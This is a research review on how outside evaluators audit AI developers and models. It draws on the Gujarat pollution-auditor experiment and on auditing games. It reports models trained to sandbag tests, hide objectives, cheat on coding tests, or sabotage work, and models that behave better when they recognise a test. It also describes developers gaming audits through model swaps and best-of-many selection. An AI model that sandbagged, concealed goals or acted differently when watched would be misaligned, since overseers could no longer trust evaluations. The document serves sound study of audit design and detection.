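- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

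The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of these plants too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both arrangements.

| | Plants hiring their own auditor | Plants in the new arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
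| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of auditors' readings over back-checks showing compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Where plants hired their own auditors, 59% of the back-checks for airborne particles were over the limit, but only 7% of the readings the auditors reported were. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

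Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new arrangement than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore came at least partly from firms responding to their incentives, not just from more honest firms joining the new arrangement.

Plants in the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. The size of the fall is less certain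 than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

The experiment can't show which part of the reform worked, because the plants got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on each other. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency, even with some back-checks. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can keep a higher fee without doing the work, or take a bribe. In the model of softened reports, the reform both lowered the gain from softening and raised the chance of exposure.

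The evidence on the bonus for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new arrangement had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump at the other plants. But the bonus started for all the auditors in the new arrangement at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. The Gujarat result therefore doesn't directly support a proposal to fund AI evaluators centrally with nothing else changed.

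### When people manage the measure

In Gujarat the auditors distorted the numbers, but even when numbers are accurate, the party being measured can improve them by changing what gets measured. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of illness that such adjustments miss.

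This gives a surgeon a reason to turn some patients away. Suppose 100 patients look equally ill in the records. Ninety have a 2% chance of dying in surgery, and ten have a 12% chance because of problems that the records don't capture. The expected death rate is 3% if the surgeon operates on everyone and 2% if the surgeon refuses those ten, although the surgeon is no more skilled and ten very ill people don't get their operation.

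In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of elderly heart patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance program. They compared the two states with others before and after the reports began. They also followed heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery, so that patients whom surgeons turned away still counted. They found that providers did select healthier patients for surgery. The reports also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. They concluded that the reports did harm, at least in the short run.

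An AI developer could do something similar with a published incident rate. If the rate covered only models that customers use, the developer could keep its riskiest uses of AI inside the company, where they wouldn't count. The rate would be accurate and would improve, but the overall risk might not fall.

The restaurant grades that Los Angeles County introduced in 1998 are the best-known success story for mandated disclosure. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores then rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. It also found that the fall in illness was too large to come only from customers moving to cleaner restaurants, which suggested that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

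*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the health result using more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report, and found that the data didn't support crediting the grades with the 20% fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness would have dropped afterwards anyway. The original study's method also found a similar "effect" in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

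The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner, because inspectors knew their scores now determined a public grade and may have become more generous near the cutoffs. The Gujarat experiment is a better example of information changing behavior, because the researchers measured emissions separately from the audits. But the information went to a regulator, so the experiment doesn't show that publishing it would have worked.

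### From factories to AI developers

Auditors' reports depend on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it isn't specific to pollution. But several features of the AI industry make the Gujarat reform harder to copy, and a few make it easier.

A similar experiment would be almost impossible to run on leading AI developers because there are only a handful of them. If a regulator randomly put three of six developers under new rules, it could choose the three in only 20 ways, so even if all three then behaved better than the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. A regulator could instead randomize which evaluator examines each new model. This would give it more cases, but many would involve the same few companies.

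Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the new arrangement than it had room for. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier AI model, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it does in financial auditing. They also say reputation may keep auditors more honest in a concentrated market, but they doubt reputation is enough without oversight, given the recent history of auditing and credit rating in the United States.

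On the other hand, a small industry is easier to watch. Around 30% of the plants in Gujarat filed no audit in a given year, and some claimed that the rules didn't apply to them. A regulator overseeing only six developers would notice a missing report immediately.

The readers are different too. An expert with a week to study a system card is in a much better position than a student with a minute to add up 20 numbers. But having some expert readers doesn't necessarily make companies write clearly. In Aghamolla and Smith's model, some investors are more sophisticated than others, and managers still sometimes use complexity to obscure information. Experts also can't recover a result that the developer left out.

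Rapid change in AI products is a bigger obstacle to rewarding evaluators for accuracy than to back-checking a single test. A developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, so a second team could repeat a test under the same conditions, which is impossible with a factory's wastewater. But rewarding accuracy requires a track record. The auditors in Gujarat measured the same pollutants for two years, while AI evaluators often have to replace their tests when new models make them obsolete.

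The hardest difference to overcome is that AI evaluation has no agreed measurement. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same procedures on the same pollutants, so a large and consistent gap between their readings was evidence of false reporting. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model can help someone build a weapon, one of them may just have found better prompts. A back-checker could still rerun an evaluator's test to confirm the reported score, which would catch invented or misreported results but not a test that was too easy to pass.

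Finally, the plants had good reason to fear a bad report, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later filed audits. If no regulator or large customer is willing to act on an AI evaluation, better incentives for evaluators might make reports more truthful without making developers more careful.

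## Experiments on what evaluators can detect at each level of access

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Black-box testers can't try every possible prompt or study a model separately from the filters around it. They also can't rely on the model's explanations of its answers, which often don't match how it reached them. Access to the internals can sometimes provide evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if users mention their politics and no classifier can recover this information from the model's activations, the model is probably not tailoring its answers to their views.

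At the time, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had mostly used black-box access. The case for deeper access therefore rested on a survey of techniques that researchers had developed on other systems, including many image classifiers. Such a survey can show which methods become possible with more access, but not whether evaluators with those methods reach the right answer more often.

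To measure what evaluators can detect at each level of access, experimenters need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. Since 2025, several groups have trained hidden behaviors into models and asked people or AI agents to find them. Researchers call these experiments auditing games.

### A hidden objective

In Anthropic's 2025 game, the experimenters trained a model to exploit known flaws in its reward model (a second model that scores answers during training) and not to reveal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. Between them, the teams could use behavioral tests, interpretability tools (methods for reading a model's internals) and analysis of the training data. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples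 of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

Four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team without the data. The result also supports outside-the-box access at least as much as white-box access, because the training data isn't part of the model.

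Human teams can play a game like this only once, since afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore replayed it with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. In one run, interpretability results suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this with further tests. These success rates may be inflated, because Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents.

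### Underperformance on purpose

A model is sandbagging if it conceals its true abilities during a test. Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous capability could mistake a sandbagging model for a weak one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that UK AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, and another team of three or four people had to decide which were sandbagging, and on which tests.

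Two of the five models were sandbagging. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on hacking tasks. The remaining three were benign, though two of them had odd behaviors such as switching languages mid-answer. The benign models made the game harder than Anthropic's, because the investigators could also lose by accusing one of them.

In the first phase, the investigators could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but they couldn't train the models. After 160 person-hours, they had correctly classified only one model, Oak, which they suspected. They had flagged all three benign models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

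They had also tried probes, which are simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes correctly identified one of the sandbagging models on many tests and were much more effective than the black-box methods. But they also gave false alarms, and the investigators didn't rely on them because they couldn't tell when the results were right. White-box access was therefore of limited use to them.

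The second phase added fine-tuning and another 80 person-hours. Training Cedar on one correct answer to a test question greatly improved its score, which exposed it. The investigators also became less suspicious of one benign model. However, they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks and wrongly lowered their suspicion of it. In the end, they judged two of the five models correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would get right on average.

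Fine-tuning did better in later analysis. One correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Training on other tests, or training the models not to refuse, didn't work. Training on the relevant test sometimes improved benign models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is can fine-tune it before testing it, without deciding whether it was sandbagging.

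The game had only one team of investigators, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues also warn that the sandbagging they trained into the models directly may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. But a model that reasons about its strategy might reveal it in its chain of thought, whereas these models could sandbag without such reasoning.

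### Tests that alter the model

Capabilities can also stay hidden when a developer has tried to remove them and only partly succeeded. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to train the model to lose its knowledge of hazardous biology. Then they tried to recover that knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six that altered the model's activations or weights.

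The original model answered 70% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. The unlearning method with the best overall score reduced this to 26%, about the same as guessing among four options. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so an evaluator with only black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack on the model's internals raised the score to 66%.

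Seven of the eight methods failed in this way, with models scoring at least 57% after the best attack on their internals. The model produced by the eighth method scored only 36%, but it often struggled to write fluently. Some of the fine-tuning attacks used biology papers, so they may have taught the models a little. But 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo even leading unlearning methods, and the models probably couldn't have learned most of the recovered knowledge in so few steps.

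Fine-tuning attacks are useful for evaluating even a closed model whose weights no attacker can reach. Che and colleagues found that models more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks, and that fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompt attack did. Evaluators can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate conservatively what undiscovered prompt attacks might achieve. The estimate could be much too pessimistic for a particular closed model, and the study tested only small models.

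### Where black-box testing did as well or better

*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison of auditing tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the models rarely disclosed their hidden behavior when asked. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

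With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, with success rates of 52% to 58%, were all black-box. They used a second AI model to write many varied inputs for the target, including kinds that a normal chat product doesn't allow, such as inputs that supply the first words of the target's answer or make it write the user's next message. These tools still count as black-box because they use only inputs and outputs, but evaluators need a more flexible interface than the public gets to run them.

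White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool, which altered activations to make the target model more honest, reduced the success rate to 22% overall. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. On the hardest group of models, no black-box or white-box tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

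Some white-box tools found good evidence that the agent failed to use. One of the models cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the known test cases. An interpretability tool correctly picked out features related to programming problems and their test formats, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so *AuditBench* probably understates what a more skilled investigator could learn from a model's internals.

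A smaller but cleaner experiment helps explain when internal access is worth having. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule. They trained some to explain the rule correctly, some to describe a false rule and some to give no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right.

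| What the agent received | Model explains its rule correctly | Model gives no explanation | Model describes a false rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions plus the explanation drawn from the model | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Decisions plus the best white-box method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method when its explanation was honest. When the explanation was false, asking made the agent's predictions slightly worse, but the best white-box method still helped. That method uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input affected the decision. Methods based on activations or on tracing circuits inside the model gave no reliable benefit. An evaluator of a real model doesn't know in advance whether its explanations are honest, which is a good reason to have both kinds of access. But using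 the internals improved predictions by only about four or five points, and the models tested were tiny and followed simple rules.

Black-box methods also work well on models that aren't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, to an Anthropic researcher who works on pre-release audits. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations using the settings of a real pre-release audit. The researcher then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

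The automated auditor's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had also found clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were easy to miss among thousands of transcripts, and the researcher caught them by reading the most suspicious conversations. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result doesn't show whether an audit would catch a model that does hide it.

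Output tests also have an advantage over white-box methods. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that output tests measure how a system behaves in practice, whatever is happening inside it. That advantage depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Evaluation awareness

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it treats as real and in none that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 0.2%. Running more tests would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 2%. Evaluators can't detect the error from the outputs alone, because a model whose true rate was 0.2% would produce the same results.

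*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model had so often written that it was being tested.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this problem. Reading the chain of thought reveals awareness only when the model writes it down. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model, it found unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness.

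An evaluator needs to know whether a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI examined this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model in tests that gave it opportunities for covert misbehavior. Removing the model's remarks about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access doesn't allow this experiment, because the evaluator has to rewrite the model's reasoning partway through.

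Evaluators with access to activations can also suppress the internal signals associated with being tested, a technique called steering. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehavior. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools as a developer's own testers, unless the developer shows that they're unnecessary or that alternatives work equally well. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because its work depends on access, but some of its evidence comes from tests the developers ran themselves.

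Other experiments have found weaker or less consistent effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing written awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites experiments in which the size, and even the direction, of steering's effect on safety-related behavior varied by model.

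Steering results are also hard to interpret. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that the signal researchers suppress may overlap with the one that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Steering would then make the model refuse less often even if its beliefs about being tested had no effect on its behavior. Steering can therefore indicate that a test result is fragile, but it doesn't show exactly how the model would behave in real use.

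### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The experiments differed in more than access to the model. The UK AISI investigators missed Oak partly because they ran out of time, and Anthropic's human teams benefited from seeing training data. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues recommended describing an evaluator's access along three separate dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time.

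The three dimensions interact. Detailed documents are of little use to an evaluator with only a few days to read them. Token probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation by reducing the number of samples an evaluator needs. But one dimension can't fully replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers) may be very hard to find through black-box access, even with all the training data.

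Charnock and colleagues combine the dimensions into three Access Levels and match these to the standards the EU Code of Practice uses to define "appropriate" access for outside evaluators.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Wording in the Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, training checkpoints, raw chain of thought and the option to switch off filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal results, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
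| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, token probabilities and control over sampling | AL1 plus internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients and filters, and fine-tuning toward a goal the evaluator defines | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

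The Code doesn't mention these levels, so the match is an interpretation. Even AL1 requires more time than some evaluators have received, including those who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for leading companies. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried AL3's white-box access on a closed model, so they placed it beyond the state of the art.

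Apollo argued four months later that access to activations should already count as state of the art for tests of deception and loss of control. The auditing experiments support AL2 more strongly than they support access to activations, because fine-tuning recovered hidden capabilities that prompts missed in both the UK AISI game and Che and colleagues' tests. The argument for activations depends more on evaluation awareness, because fine-tuning and token probabilities don't directly show whether a model thinks it is being tested.

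The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions, which may concern the whole company, whereas Access Levels describe what an evaluator receives for testing one model.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier model developers. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly, including those from internal use. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

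An audit can therefore score high on one scale and low on the other. An evaluator with AL3 access could examine every activation of a model and still know nothing about how the company guards the weights or uses the model internally. The evaluator would also need some way to confirm that this was the model the company deploys. Another auditor could investigate the company's security through documents and interviews without examining the model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the facts they depend on change, for example when the company updates the model.

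### Matching access to the claim

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim it is checking. The table below gives the least access that would allow a useful check of each of five common claims, judging from these experiments and proposals. None of these checks would prove a claim.

| Claim | Minimum access | What would remain uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product's safeguards block a given set of known attacks | Black-box access to the exact version that customers use, with its filters on | Whether a new attack would work |
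| The model can't give expert help with a biological weapon | A helpful-only version and fine-tuning, with at least 20 business days (close to AL2) | Whether better training or prompting would bring out the capability |
| The model has no hidden objective | Black-box access with control over the format of the conversation, plus samples of the training data | Whether the auditors missed it, as they did in 42% of runs with the best *AuditBench* tool |
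| The model behaves as well in real use as it does in tests | Raw chain of thought, activations and the ability to steer the model (part of AL3) | Whether steering changed the model's beliefs about being tested or affected its behavior directly |
| The system card leaves out no important test result | Outside-the-box access to internal test records and staff (close to AAL-2) | Whether the company withheld or altered records |

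## Faking and verifying what an evaluator is shown

An evaluator with good tests and plenty of time can still reach the wrong conclusion if the developer supplies misleading material. The developer might submit one model for testing and give customers another, try many versions and submit only the one that scored best, or hand over records that are missing something important. Any of these can happen by accident, so misleading material doesn't prove that the developer was dishonest.

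### Testing one model and deploying another

In the best-known case of faking test results, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emissions controls fully only during a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced this in September 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the discrepancy by driving the cars around with portable measuring equipment.

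Computer scientists call it fairwashing when a company makes a decision system look fair to an auditor while treating its users differently. Most research on it covers simple yes-or-no systems, such as those that approve loans, because these allow exact proofs. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much unfairness a company can add after it passes an audit. In their model, the auditor sees the system's decisions on a limited number of cases. The company can then deploy any other system that makes the same decisions on those cases.

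Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, 500 from each of two groups, and approves half of each group. An auditor checks 100 decisions and certifies the system. The bank then switches to a system that approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and keeps the 100 audited decisions as they were. In general, the gap in approval rates that the bank can create is at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s},$$

where $N$ is the number of decisions it would like to reverse (here 500), $B$ is the number the auditor checked and $s$ is the size of the larger group. With 100 checks, the gap can reach at least 80 percentage points whichever cases the auditor picks. With 400 checks, it can still reach 20.

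This is a worst case, because it assumes the company can change every unaudited decision individually. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary statistical models and neural networks, it could manipulate the audit less than the formula allows, but larger audits didn't eliminate the problem. Large models come closer to the worst case. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company using a large model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy, and recommends giving regulators more than black-box access.

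Auditors can make manipulation harder by using information of their own. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a set of cases with known correct answers. A company that fakes fairness has to change some of its answers, and too many wrong answers reveal the manipulation. But the auditor must keep the set private, because a company that knows it can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Even with a private set, companies in the experiments could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Larger audits eliminated this in only one of four setups, where the task was to judge whether people in photos were smiling. An honest system would rarely get this easy task wrong, so unexpected errors stood out. Evaluators of leading AI models usually have more difficulty detecting manipulation,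 since they often don't know what an honest answer would look like.

The other option is to measure the product in ordinary use, which worked on Volkswagen. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor can't detect a successful manipulation if the company controls the only interface the auditor uses. A second source can help even if it is imperfect. In a test on census data, using 127 of 750 queries as cross-checks caught the manipulation 70% of the time, although the method of matching the two sources was right only 94% of the time. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues stress that the auditor must measure this error rate independently, because a company that supplies the figure can disguise its manipulation as ordinary error.

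### Detecting a swapped model

An evaluator could check the answers a chatbot gives through a test interface by comparing them with answers obtained through an ordinary customer account. This requires a way to tell whether the same model wrote both.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on open-weight models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They focused mainly on providers who secretly save money, for example by serving a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights less precisely and is cheaper to run.

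| Method | What Cai and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Train a classifier to recognise each model's style | About 50% accuracy at telling quantised copies from originals, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family and developer at best, and a hidden instruction can make it name another |
| Compare many answers statistically | Almost no power to detect a swap once only a fifth of the answers come from the substitute |
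| Compare benchmark scores | Often too close to distinguish, such as 78.2% and 77.8% for a large Llama model and its quantised copy |
| Compare token probabilities | The strongest signal, but it requires a copy of the genuine model |

It is hard to detect when a provider has substituted a quantised copy of a model, but detection methods do much better on cruder swaps. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a style classifier distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. But a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

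Token probabilities are harder to use on closed models because outsiders don't have a copy to compare against. An evaluator who tested the model before release could save its answers and probabilities and use them as a reference later. However, some differences would have innocent causes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged 78% of swaps to a different base model and only 8% of small changes to the same model's randomness setting. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which the provider had only changed the model's reasoning effort. Developers often change such settings, so a flag from a test like this justifies asking questions, but it is weak evidence of fraud.

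### Submitting the best of many attempts

A developer can also mislead an evaluator when both the model and its score are genuine. Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena, has visitors pick the better of two anonymous answers. It scores each model on its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller AI company with models on the leaderboard.

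Selecting the best score biases it upwards even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true level plus some random noise, and the highest of many scores is usually one with lucky noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the highest of $n$ scores is

$$\mu+\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

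where $\mu$ is the true level and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The integral is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. So the best of 27 equally good versions scores about two standard deviations above its true level.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to measure the noise in the scores. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about ±20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 if they are 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical copies would then score about 20 points too high.

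LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that a difference of this size is within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a company that can choose between two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. LMArena's objection to the paper's larger estimates is stronger. Those estimates come from simulations of choosing among versions that really differ in quality, and Singh and colleagues report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own estimate of the bias was about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. This would fit noise of about 5 points per score, since the highest of 50 scores is expected to be 2.25 standard deviations above the mean.

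*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending LMArena, distinguishes picking a version that is better from picking one that scored well by luck. Helping a company find its best model is a legitimate use of a leaderboard, and the bias from luck shrinks as new votes come in. For example, if a score rests on 1,000 votes from the private test and 3,000 new ones, only a quarter of the original bias remains. This defence works only if the company releases the version it tested.

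When Meta launched Llama 4, it advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, according to the announcement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). People could download only a different version. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters, and it planned to test the standard version too, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

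In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Anyone could compare the two versions because the standard model's weights were public. If Maverick had been closed, LMArena would have had to rely on whichever version Meta chose to serve.

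Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows companies to test several versions in private, but scores that began in private testing stay marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. This is a company attestation, a developer's formal statement that information it gives an evaluator is true. It gives Arena grounds to remove a model if the statement proves false, but doesn't help Arena detect a false statement.

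A developer can also make a model look safer than it is by testing many versions and reporting only the best result. Suppose 27 versions of a model each misbehave in 5% of cases, and the developer tests each one on 1,000 prompts. The standard deviation of each result is about 0.7 percentage points, so the best version will appear to misbehave in only about 3.6% of cases. An evaluator can remove this bias by retesting the chosen version on new prompts, but this helps less if the developer has tuned the model to the style of the test, as Meta did with Arena.

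Deeper access to the submitted model doesn't reveal the versions that the developer rejected. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes editing a model's parameters by hand from training many models and choosing a favourable one. An auditor with the training data and code can detect the editing. The choice can stay hidden even if the auditor retrains the model with the same code and data, because the chosen model was genuinely trained. The paper suggests that developers register their plans in advance so that an auditor can compare the plans with the code and data. Advance registration is also a remedy for suppressed test results.

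### Records with something missing

Internal records can mislead even when everything in them is accurate, because the reader can't see what is missing. Facebook shared data with academic researchers so they could study misinformation on the site. According to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021), the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, those who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. People with little interest in politics were missing, so the data were likely to distort what the researchers wanted to measure.

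Researchers used flawed data from Facebook for about two years before anyone noticed. ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto, an Italian social media researcher, who found that the data didn't match a report Facebook had published for the general public. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised.

Researchers knew about another gap in the dataset, which included only links that users had shared publicly at least 100 times. Jennifer Allen and colleagues had found that this limitation exaggerated the share of clicks going to fake news by as much as four times. When they learned of the missing users, they repeated the analysis with corrected data and reported in an addendum to their original research note that their main finding held. Until Facebook corrected the data, they had no way to estimate the effect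 of the missing users as they had for the sharing threshold.

AI evaluators who rely on a company's internal test results, incident logs or transcripts risk being misled by what the company selects. Transcript selection was an issue in the investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An evaluator who receives 500 transcripts should at least ask how many exist and how the 500 were chosen. Drawing a random sample from an index of all the transcripts is better, though the developer still compiles the index. The evaluator can check the index against sources that the developer would find harder to edit consistently, such as billing records, or interview staff separately about which tests they ran.

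### The security case for limiting access

Developers could prevent many of these problems by letting evaluators inspect everything, but they have reason to protect their weights and training data as well as their training methods and the details of safeguards. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that weights can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and that training data may include personal information. Developers can also have less respectable motives, such as hiding their use of copyrighted material. Trade secrets also lead to disputes over what evaluators may publish.

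Even limited access can leak information. Cai and colleagues mention that researchers used a feature of some companies' interfaces to reconstruct the full set of probabilities behind each token, and that several providers then removed or restricted the feature. This made the models harder to copy but also took a useful tool away from auditors.

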